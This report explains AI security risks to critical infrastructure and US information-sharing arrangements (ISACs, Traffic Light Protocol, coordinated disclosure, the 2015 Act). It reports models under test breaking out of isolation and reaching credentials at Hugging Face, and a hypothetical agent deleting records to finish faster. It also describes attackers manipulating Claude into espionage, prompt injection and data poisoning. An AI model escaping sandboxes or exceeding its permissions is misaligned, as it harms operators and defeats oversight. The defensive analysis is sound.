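# Security risks of AI in critical infrastructure and the government forums for sharing information about them

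## Critical infrastructure, AI risks and why information has to be shared

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, banking, hospitals and telecommunications. An operator is a company or public body that runs one of these systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects the security of these systems because attackers use it as a tool and operators build it into the systems they run. Governments have responded partly by setting up forums, which are standing arrangements for operators, security agencies and AI developers (companies that build general-purpose AI models) to exchange security information.

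### What counts as critical, and who owns it

In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States that the incapacity or destruction" of them would gravely weaken security, the economy, or public health or safety. That wording is still law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Presidential directives divide critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and give each a lead agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for water and the Treasury for finance. The Department of Homeland Security leads or co-leads ten sectors through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). AI developers have no sector of their own, and the closest fit is information technology, which includes software developers and hardware makers.

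The definition has proved hard to apply. Homeland Security's national database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Even a careful list can miss important assets, because large systems sometimes depend on small facilities. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan threatened the whole gas distribution system. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats, and carmakers temporarily stopped production.

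Private companies own and operate most US critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness*, though many water utilities are public bodies. The US government mostly relies on voluntary cooperation with these owners. The Congressional Research Service notes that most members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, do the same. A government therefore often depends on a power company to report an intrusion.

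### Why a water plant is not an office

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes and equipment, such as pumps, turbines and valves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares it with office IT in its guide to securing such systems. The differences between the two determine what an operator can do with a warning.

Plant equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office equipment, and it may run an operating system whose maker no longer issues fixes. Updates are harder to install in a plant than in an office, where restarting a machine can be enough. Restarting plant equipment can halt production, so the owner schedules the outage days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant test the update thoroughly before installing it. Many plant systems also lack encryption,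 password protection or error logging. Without logs, an operator who receives a warning may have no records to check it against.

A failure in a plant can injure people or poison a river, whereas a failure in an office typically delays business. NIST therefore treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a control room it could keep an engineer from closing a valve. Isolation used to protect a lot of plant equipment, but operators have given up much of that isolation by replacing proprietary systems with cheap standard networking and remote access.

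### Three kinds of AI risk

Attackers can use AI against operators, even those whose plants contain no AI. For example, a criminal who knows how to break into office networks but has never seen a pump controller can use a capable model to explain the controller's manual, write code that sends it commands and suggest what to try when the code fails.

Attackers can also target the AI systems that operators use. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, warns that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or deployment software to produce wrong results or get around safety measures. For example, a water plant might train a model to flag abnormal chlorine readings. An attacker who slips false readings into the training data could teach the model to treat a dangerous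 level as normal. Another method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read.

AI that operators have built into their own processes can also fail with no attacker involved. If a water treatment plant switches to a river whose water does not resemble the data behind its dosing model, the model's recommendations slowly get worse. CISA and its partners call this drift. They also warn that false alarms can distract staff, and that staff who rely on AI for long enough can lose the skill to run equipment by hand. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

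An operator may not know at first whether it faces sabotage or an ordinary malfunction. A dosing model that starts recommending too little chlorine looks much the same either way, and the cause takes longer to find when the model's reasoning is hard to inspect. Most existing information-sharing channels cover attacks and security flaws but not drifting models, even though the same product may be drifting at many other plants. CISA and its partners want AI vendors to tell operators about signs that a product can give improper advice, in addition to sending the usual notices about security flaws.

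### What each party can see

In the pump controller example, the AI developer can see the criminal's requests to its model, and perhaps the account and payment details behind them, but it probably cannot tell which plant is the target. If the criminal downloaded a model and runs it privately, the developer sees nothing. The plant's operator sees a strange login at night but does not know that an AI model wrote the code, or that a plant two states away had the same login last week. A security agency may recognize the address as one that a foreign intelligence service uses, but it cannot see what happens inside a private plant unless somebody shares that information. The company that made the controller's software can fix the flaw but may be the last to hear of it.

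According to NIST's guide to sharing threat information, pooling these views can allow "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase from the security specialist Tony Sager.

### What they exchange, and through whom

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack that others can look for in their own systems. NIST's examples include the internet address of a server that controls malicious software, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and the subject line of a malicious email. Congress's definition in the U.S. Code (2024) is broader and includes methods of defeating a security control. US legal protection for companies that share information depends on the exact wording of this definition.

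The two kinds of information need different handling. An indicator is most useful when it spreads fast, because attackers can change an address within hours. News of a vulnerability is dangerous until a fix exists. Security researchers and software makers therefore practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and publication follows once there is a fix. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-established coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the roles. A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor. The vendor prepares a patch, and deployers install it. A coordinator can step in when many vendors are involved, when vendor and reporter disagree, or when the flaw could affect major infrastructure. The more parties know about a flaw and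 the longer they wait, the more likely a leak is, and someone else may find the same flaw in the meantime.

Many of the daily warnings pass through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), member-run bodies that each circulate threat information within one sector. The model dates from a presidential directive of May 1998, after which the US government asked each sector to set one up. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, they are typically nonprofits, and most take incident reports and send out warnings around the clock. When a member reports something odd, the center's analysts compare it with other reports and send the other members a warning with advice on what to do. The centers share information with one another and with government through the National Council of ISACs, which has 28 member organizations.

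An ISAC depends on its members' interest. The Congressional Research Service reports that the food and agriculture sector founded one in 2002 and closed it in 2008 because it lacked active users. It returned under that name in 2023, within the information technology sector's ISAC. The space industry, by contrast, started its own in 2019, although the government does not count space as a critical sector.

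Senders control how far a warning travels with the Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, a set of labels that an international association of incident response teams maintains. The current rules, as CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) sets them out, are these:

| Label | Who may receive it from you |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody; it is for the individual recipients only |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in your own organization who need to know |
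| TLP:AMBER | People in your organization and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Your wider community, such as peers in your sector, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are not legally binding and do not override freedom-of-information laws. They work because people who ignore them stop receiving warnings. The US government follows them for that reason, and the White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) describes trust in data handling as a key part of working with partners. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC, goes further and writes the labels into its operating rules, as its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* explains.

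Sharing restrictions can cause problems for small operators. Under the CISA guide, a utility that hires an outside firm to run its cybersecurity needs the sender's permission to show that firm a TLP:AMBER warning, even if the firm is the only party able to act on it.

### One warning, from detection to patch

The following case is invented, but the roles and sharing rules are real.

1. On day 1 an AI developer's misuse team finds an account using its model to write code that gets past the login on one brand of pump controller. The developer closes the account. It sends CISA the code and the internet addresses behind the account, labeled TLP:AMBER.
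2. CISA matches two of the addresses to servers that a foreign hacking group has used before. With the developer's consent, it tells the controller's maker about the suspected flaw.
3. CISA also wants to warn water utilities, but the label gets in the way. CISA can give the water sector's ISAC a copy, but the ISAC could not pass it on to members without the developer's permission. CISA asks. On day 2 the developer agrees that water utilities and their cybersecurity contractors may have the addresses.
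4. The ISAC alerts its members. At one plant, a contractor searches the logs and finds that somebody logged in from one of the addresses two nights earlier. The utility tells the ISAC and CISA, disconnects remote access and sends staff to operate the pumps on site.
5. On day 4 the maker reproduces the flaw. It would normally stay quiet until it had a patch, but attackers are already using the flaw. The maker and CISA publish an advisory at once, labeled TLP:CLEAR, telling every owner of the controller to take it off the internet.
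6. On day 20 the maker has a patch. The AI developer, which reported the flaw, confirms that the code no longer works, and the maker tells its customers.
7. The utility tests the patch on a spare controller, waits for a planned shutdown on day 41, installs it and tells the maker that it works.

CERT/CC describes participants in coordinated disclosure as repeatedly asking what they should do, who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when they have nothing left to do and nobody else to inform, which here takes about six weeks.

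Most of that time was spent writing the patch and waiting for the shutdown, and no forum could have shortened the wait by much. Sharing information led to the disconnection on day 2, which kept the intruder out while the flaw remained. That sharing depended on several voluntary decisions. If the AI developer had only closed the account, as it could have, nobody would have searched the plant's logs.

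Companies have reasons not to report an intrusion, since doing so can bring bad publicity, lawsuits or a regulator's attention. The OECD found that operators also fear having to pay for repairs once others know about their weaknesses, and that some companies may prefer to benefit from others' reports without contributing their own. NIST adds that attackers who get hold of security logs can learn how an organization defends itself.

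### Four questions to ask of any forum

**Who is in the forum?** In the invented case, the warning needed an AI developer, a security agency, a software maker and an operator. A forum that lacks one of them has to reach it some other way. The operator's size also matters, because a council of chief executives will not include the contractor who reads the logs at a small utility.

**What is shared?** General advice, threat indicators and details of unpatched vulnerabilities need different degrees of secrecy and speed. Another question is whether a forum accepts reports of AI failures not caused by an attack.

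Those who share information may be protected by a law that limits lawsuits against them, by confidentiality rules, or only by trust that recipients will follow a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label.

Counting meetings and members is easier than counting plants that have fixed security flaws, and agencies have not always tried to track such improvements. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office found that the Department of Homeland Security did not systematically record whether companies improved their security after the department surveyed them, according to the Congressional Research Service.

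## Documented AI risks to essential services, 2025 and 2026

Most of the recorded AI-related harm from 2025 and 2026 consists of stolen data and interrupted computer services. There is much less evidence that AI has helped anyone interfere with physical equipment such as pumps, turbines or valves. In 2025, an AI developer discovered the best-known AI-assisted attack campaign by monitoring its own model, while the warnings about such attacks in autumn 2026 came from security agencies and from victims who reported break-ins.

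### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's AI model, Claude, into spying on other organizations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work under human supervision, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack with so little human involvement.

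Anthropic's own monitoring first detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, according to the company's report, *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed the accounts involved as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly on November 13, about two months after the first detection.

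Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and said the attackers got into a small number of them. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's account of a congressional hearing on the campaign, describes all of the targets as American, but Anthropic, which had the logs, called them global.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate because it rests on the company's own records. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the attackers had to check its results.

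The attackers had Claude carry out the break-ins, so Anthropic could identify the targets from the model's work. Someone who only asks a model to explain a manual leaves far less evidence.

Anthropic's public report contained no threat indicators, though the company may have shared some privately. A utility that read the report in November learned that such attacks were possible but could not use it to check whether this group had entered its network.

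### AI models that broke in during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI models under test compromised systems at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and software. No criminal or foreign government was behind it. On July 29 the campaign group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Congress about the incident and called for enforceable safety standards for such tests. Accounts differ on whose models took part. Public Citizen calls it the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, while Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, names models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

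The case matters to operators because companies download models and code from sites like this one, so a break-in there could in principle spread to them. It also differs from the espionage campaign, in which Anthropic reported someone else's misuse of its product. A developer whose test gets out of control has to tell the victim that it caused the break-in. An early call could save days of investigation, because the victim's logs may look much as they would after a criminal break-in.

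Hugging Face was one of several cases. Johnson reports that a House hearing on December 2, 2026 covered a series of hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others over the previous six months. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told lawmakers that such incidents "trace back to human decisions" because people had set the models' objectives and supervised the runs.

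Nick Leiserson, who heads the cybersecurity center at the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, testified at the same hearing. The institute's page for his testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026), describes the testimony's evidence as three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage. Including the outage was sensible because essential services can fail without being attacked. Leiserson also told lawmakers that unless a planned federal reporting rule takes effect, news of private-sector incidents might reach the government only "in some soda straw way" (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). If so, official figures on AI-assisted attacks omit many incidents.

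### What the autumn 2026 figures count

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. CyberScoop covered the statement that month in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Both make it harder for an AI developer to spot the attacker the way Anthropic did in 2025. With resold access, the developer may see only the reseller's account.

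The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The statement supports the claim that AI lets attackers attempt more intrusions, but it gives little reason to think AI was helping them get into well-defended organizations.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, published in November 2026. In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day.

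But the regulator was counting breach reports, and one attack can produce several. If an intruder breaks into one company that stores data for 50 others, all 50 may have to file a report. Reports can also arrive well after the break-in. Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI, but a count of unauthorized access cannot establish that. To attribute the rise to AI, investigators would need to know what share of the intrusions showed signs of AI use and how that share had changed since spring.

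The FBI announcement *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (December 5, 2026) warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). The FBI based its description on reports from victims and others and on its own investigations.

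The announcement centers on ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Attackers started misusing it within weeks of its July release, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of news coverage. The tool automates the work from scouting a network to stealing data, while people still pick the targets and supervise.

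Investigators can recognize such an attack by the intruder's behavior or by traces of the tool. The intruder makes decisions very quickly, rewrites a failed request almost at once and immediately uses any password it finds. Speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary automated tools are fast too. A trace of the tool, such as the word "artex" in the label that a program gives when it contacts a website, is better evidence, although the FBI notes that attackers can change or fake these labels.

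The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX on November 13, roughly three months after the earliest known misuse. The alert dated malicious use to August at the latest, though the FBI may have worked out that date only in hindsight. ARTEX kept spreading after it was removed on October 8 from GitHub, the site that had hosted it. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of them first seen after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

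The FBI named no victims and gave no total. Skinner reports that CISA said in the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. This is good evidence that attackers are using AI against essential services, but it does not show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway with older tools.

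### How close attackers have come to plant equipment

"An attack on critical infrastructure" can mean different things. An intruder may steal customer records from a power company's office network without reaching the network that runs the plant. An intruder who does reach the plant's network still has to send a command that the equipment obeys. Even then, a safety system or an alert engineer may prevent any harm.

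The AI-assisted campaigns described above mostly involved office systems. Anthropic's list of targets included chemical manufacturers, but the company described theft of information and did not claim that anyone had interfered with a chemical process. The FBI describes intrusions that range from scouting to data theft, and directs its advice particularly at organizations with web applications, customer portals, cloud systems and links to suppliers. It also counts government and law enforcement among the affected sectors, so intrusions into "multiple critical infrastructure sectors" may not have involved operational technology.

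Attackers struck industrial sites in 2026. In October, *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks* (Jones, 2026) reported on attacks against key sites and on unforced errors at leading AI companies. Attackers were breaking into industrial equipment long before they had capable language models, so an attack on a water plant is not in itself evidence that AI was involved.

Some of the most alarming descriptions are hypothetical. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Andy Ogles took it as given that Chinese state hackers were already inside US power and water systems, and asked the audience to imagine such a hacker using an AI model that finds and exploits unknown flaws faster than any human team. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the transcript.

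There is still good reason to expect more attempts. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit founded by leading AI companies, told the hearing that small operators in water, health care and local government may now be worth an attacker's time when they were not before. A criminal who would need a week to learn a small town's unusual control system, and could expect a ransom of a few thousand dollars, will probably go elsewhere. If an AI model cuts that week to an afternoon, the town becomes a reasonable target even though its equipment is no weaker than it was.

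*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for stronger defenses at large water utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. Warnings are of little use to a small utility if nobody there can act on them.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at hacking for general release. The company's Project Glasswing gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Ogles put the number at roughly 50 large companies.

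The difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it helps in judging what was new. Someone might find, for example, that a program crashes when a user enters a very long name. Exploiting that flaw means turning the crash into control of the machine, which is often much harder and may require combining several flaws. A defender can fix the bug as soon as someone finds it, without the working exploit that an attacker needs.

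Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On Epoch's estimate, ordinary progress would have produced a model this good at exploitation by about November 2026, so defenders lost some months to prepare for a problem they would soon have faced anyway.

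Meserole was calmer, telling the June hearing that the latest models' abilities were in line with forecasts from more than a year earlier and were no sudden jump. His forum's members, who include Anthropic and its main competitors, have an interest in how Congress sees the risk. But his view is close to Epoch's, because a seven-month lead is a large step in a trend that was already rising steeply.

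Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser who runs a company that secures AI-written code, told the hearing that Mythos was still finding buffer overflows, a well-known type of bug first described in 1972. (A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold, which can let an attacker overwrite adjacent memory.) Cable was worried about the number of vulnerabilities. He said that only 6 percent of the 1,500 that Anthropic had disclosed using Mythos had been fixed.

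That leaves about 1,400 open flaws, though the hearing took place only about two months after the model's release, and many fixes take longer than that. Cable also has a commercial interest in the issue, as the seller of a product meant to prevent such flaws. Still, the backlog shows that a model can report flaws much faster than software maintainers can check the reports, write fixes and make sure the fixes break nothing else.

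When attackers get better at exploiting flaws, a published patch also becomes more dangerous to anyone who has not installed it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and work out the flaw. If AI helps them turn that knowledge into a working exploit sooner, organizations that patch slowly are exposed for longer. Plants are among the slowest to patch, as the three-week wait in the invented pump controller case illustrates.

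Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told the same hearing that her team had recently found its first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not had time to fix. The finding shows that this has happened at least once but gives little indication of how common it is.

On July 7, 2026, the European Central Bank wrote to major eurozone lenders asking for comprehensive plans on AI-driven cyber risk by the end of October, according to *What You Need to Know — and Do — Now*, a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm considered this the most prescriptive response by any major central bank so far.

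### Outages from hurried patching

In November 2026, a run of technology outages in the United States grounded flights and interrupted major communications and banking systems. Senior officials told a House committee on November 18 that they had no evidence of an attack, which many people had suspected, and pointed to routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*).

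Several lawmakers went further and blamed AI indirectly. Senator Mark Warner said that AI was finding vulnerabilities in enormous numbers of systems at once, pushing companies and agencies to patch immediately and straining systems never built for that pace. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) collects these statements and cites a newspaper report that industry and government officials had given lawmakers the same explanation in private briefings.

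The evidence for the link to AI is suggestive but incomplete. Officials who testified publicly said the rate of patching was rising, but they did not say that AI had found the flaws being patched. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called the outages unrelated, while Representative James Walkinshaw insisted that they were no coincidence. Both could be right, because two companies can install different patches and suffer different faults while hurrying for the same reason. Settling the question would take a technical account of each outage, showing which patch failed, who found the flaw it fixed and how much testing the company skipped.

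If the explanation holds, finding more flaws has a downside for essential services even when defenders find them. Representative Jim Himes accepted that faster patching might cause more frequent outages but still called the pace vital. That trade-off may well be right for an office network, but it is much worse for a plant, where an untested update can stop the pumps. A body that passes on thousands of AI-found flaws therefore has to help operators decide which ones can wait, which is part of the purpose of the US government's new clearinghouse.

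### AI inside control systems

Operators are also bringing AI into their plants themselves. The joint guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven other agencies issued in December 2025 deals with this risk. It is a set of warnings and recommendations, so it should not be read as a record of accidents. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks in a plant, and train staff accordingly.
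2. Consider whether AI suits the job at all, and deal with the security of the data and the role of the vendor.
3. Set up governance: decide who is responsible, and keep testing the model.
4. Build in human oversight and ways for the system to fail safely.

The second principle is that operators should compare AI with simpler options. For example, a vibration sensor with a fixed alarm threshold might detect pump wear well enough for a water utility. A machine learning model may detect wear earlier, but the utility then has to maintain the model, secure it and understand its mistakes.

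The guidance distinguishes models that predict a number, such as the time until a part fails, from large language models. Predictive models are typically used close to the equipment, while language models are more often used in the business systems above it, where they might summarize maintenance records. A bad summary is a nuisance if an engineer reads it before doing anything, but it becomes a safety problem if someone connects the language model to the controls and lets it act on its own output.

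To train or run a model, an operator may also have to hand over network diagrams, control logic or years of sensor readings, often to a vendor, and these would be very useful to someone planning an attack. The agencies therefore want operators' contracts to specify where the data goes and whether the vendor may use it for training. They also favor designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into the plant. An intruder who takes over the AI system could then falsify its advice but could not use it to reach the pumps directly.

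Vendors sometimes add AI to equipment in an update, without the operator choosing it. The guidance tells operators to ask vendors what AI a product contains and to seek the ability to turn it off. Operators who do not know what AI their equipment contains may receive a warning about a faulty model without realizing that they are using it.

The agencies hold people responsible for safety even where AI gives the advice. At the water utility, an engineer would approve any change in chlorine dosing before it took effect, and fixed limits outside the model would reject a dangerous dose even if the engineer missed it. Staff would need to practice dosing by hand so they could switch off the model without stopping the water supply. The guidance also asks operators to add AI failures to their incident response plans, which means deciding in advance who may disconnect the model and whom to call.

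## The US information-sharing law of 2015 and its record

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects US companies that share threat indicators with one another or with the government. Many people call it CISA 2015, so it is easily confused with the agency CISA, which Congress established three years later. Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years. It has since let the Act lapse twice and keeps it in force through short extensions.

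In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU computer worm reached an estimated 10 percent of the world's internet-connected devices. According to CNAS, a financial industry information-sharing group knew about the worm hours before the US government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. Before the 2015 law, a company that reported a flaw in its own systems risked exposing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust scrutiny or facing a shareholder lawsuit.

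### What companies may share

The Act covers threat indicators and defensive measures. A defensive measure is a technique that detects, prevents or limits an attack, such as a filter that blocks a malicious file. Techniques that damage someone else's system without permission do not qualify, so the Act gives victims no right to hack their attackers.

The main permission is in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. For a cybersecurity purpose, a company may share either kind of information with any other company, with state and local governments or with the federal government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Recipients must respect any lawful restrictions the sender puts on the information, which arguably gives a Traffic Light Protocol label some legal force that it lacks by itself.

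The law also lets companies monitor their own systems for cybersecurity purposes, and other organizations' systems with written consent. This should allow an AI developer to scan requests sent to its model for signs of an attack.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows at the time to be personal and that is not directly related to the threat. Suppose a utility wants to share a log entry that shows a login from an unfamiliar address and names an engineer who was working that night. It can keep the address but must remove the engineer's name, unless the intruder was using the engineer's account. The company does not have to investigate every string of characters in the log, and it may use software to remove the personal information.

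### What protects those who share

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act. The American Public Power Association says publicly owned power utilities count as private entities for this purpose.

A company that shares information with the federal government generally gets this protection only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's process, by email, web form or automated feed. The law makes exceptions for follow-up conversations about an indicator the company has already shared and for talks with the company's federal regulator.

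The immunity also covers monitoring that the Act permits, but it does not cover security failures that lead to a break-in. If customers sue a utility because weak passwords let an intruder steal their data, the Act gives the utility no defense.

The Act lets competitors exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. They still may not fix prices, divide up markets, or swap customer lists or plans for future competition. Two AI developers could therefore compare the internet addresses behind a hacking campaign, but the Act would not protect them if they also compared prices.

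Agencies may not release shared indicators under federal or state public-records laws. Sharing does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. Regulators may not use the indicators to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they may use them when writing cybersecurity rules. These protections cover only indicators and defensive measures, so a wider discussion between officials and executives needs separate protection.

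The Act does not require anyone to share information, warn others or act on a warning, so the AI developer in the hypothetical pump controller case did not have to tell anyone.

### Does the wording cover AI?

The Act does not specifically address AI, and CNAS reports that Homeland Security's latest guidance on the Act, from November 2025, does not mention it. A company's lawyers therefore have to work out how general wording applies to each case.

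Much depends on the term "cybersecurity threat", which the U.S. Code defines as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition leaves out actions that only break a consumer's terms of service. It also leaves out anything the First Amendment protects. "Information system" includes industrial control systems, so an attack on a pump controller counts. (The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) describes operational technology as not explicitly covered, which is hard to square with that wording.)

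An AI developer might find someone using an account to ask its model for code that gets past the login on a pump controller. The developer can probably share both the code and the addresses behind the account with confidence, because the code is a method of defeating a security control, one of the kinds of indicator listed in the law, and the addresses help to identify the threat.

An AI company has a weaker claim to the law's protection when it shares information about an account that has broken its rules without threatening anyone's system. A customer who resells access to a model, for example, may only be violating the terms of service. Distillation, which means querying a model systematically and training a competing model on the answers, raises the same difficulty. The customer pays for access and breaks into nothing, so it is unclear whether this is an unauthorized effort to harm a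 system's confidentiality or merely a breach of contract. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, also calls for new definitions, although he thinks one could make a good argument that the current ones cover much of what AI requires.

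The law is easier to apply to a poisoned model, at least when the attacker broke in. Someone who breaks in and adds false chlorine readings to a water plant's training data has made an unauthorized effort to harm the integrity of that data, and a description of the false readings would help other plants look for them. It is less clear how the law applies if the attacker put misleading text on a public website and waited for a developer to collect it, because people are generally free to publish what they like on their own sites.

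The Act probably does not cover a model that drifts without an attacker. Drift of this kind involves no unauthorized effort, and it is not a vulnerability in the legal sense because it does not help anyone defeat a security control.

The definition requires an "action" but does not specify that a person must take it, so it may cover a model's own harmful action. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got past the isolation controls on their tests, and the intruding agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The route out of the test environment was a method of defeating a security control, so OpenAI or Hugging Face could probably share it under the Act. But the Act would not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit over the break-in itself.

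It is unclear how the Act applies to a model that an operator has deliberately given access to its systems. Suppose a utility lets an AI agent manage maintenance records, and the agent deletes a month of them to finish a task faster. The agent was allowed to use the system but presumably not to delete the records. Whether the deletion was "unauthorized" depends on how one reads the permission, and the utility's lawyers might well advise against sharing information about it until they have an answer. Test results showing that a model tends to behave this way fit the Act's wording even less well, because they describe a tendency rather than a particular threat.

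### Why a utility stays silent

Legal certainty would not be enough to make every company share. Suppose a utility discovers a break-in. Telling others would cost it $200,000 in expected legal and reputational harm, and would save fifty other utilities $20,000 each, or $1 million in total. Sharing would leave the group $800,000 better off, but the utility that discovered the break-in would bear the cost and receive none of the savings, so it says nothing.

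Suppose $150,000 of the cost is legal risk and $50,000 is reputational harm. A law that removed all the legal risk would cut the utility's cost to $50,000, and the utility would still lose money by sharing. The Act removes less than that, because it does not stop lawsuits over the break-in itself.

To see whether the utility would benefit overall if the others shared too, suppose that each of the 51 utilities discovers one such break-in a year. The table shows what one utility gains or loses over the year.

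| What the utility does | The other fifty stay silent | The other fifty share |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Shares, without liability protection | −$200,000 | $800,000 |
| Shares, with liability protection | −$50,000 | $950,000 |

The utility does better by staying silent, whatever the others do. If all 51 reason this way, they end up with nothing, although each could have had $950,000.

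Under a reciprocity rule, where only utilities that share can receive warnings, a utility that stays silent gets nothing instead of $1 million, so sharing is clearly better. In this example, sharing would be better even without liability protection. The protection mainly makes a sharing group easier to start, because it lowers the cost of sharing. A utility needs warnings from more than ten others to justify joining at a cost of $200,000, but from only three at $50,000.

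Economists described the problem well before the Act. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed in a 2003 model that sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security at a lower cost, but that without suitable incentives each firm will try to use the others' information and withhold its own. In a 2005 model, Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found that the benefits of sharing increase with a firm's size and with the level of competition in its industry. Under their model, a small-town water utility with no competitors would gain less from sharing than a large bank.

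Under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, the 2015 Act does not permit federal agencies to withhold indicators from a company because it has shared none, or to make grants and contracts depend on sharing. This keeps a voluntary program from becoming compulsory in practice. A small utility with nothing to report can still get warnings, but so can companies that have information and choose not to share it.

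An ISAC, which is not a federal agency, can set stricter membership rules. It would still find reciprocity hard to enforce, because it cannot easily tell a member that hides a break-in from one that had none. Congress can also make reporting mandatory, as it chose to do for serious incidents in a separate law in 2022.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The government's main channel under the Act is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that CISA launched in 2016 to pass indicators from machine to machine. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment, which can then block a malicious address automatically. Few small water utilities are likely to have staff who can set this up, though an ISAC can take part and pass on what it receives.

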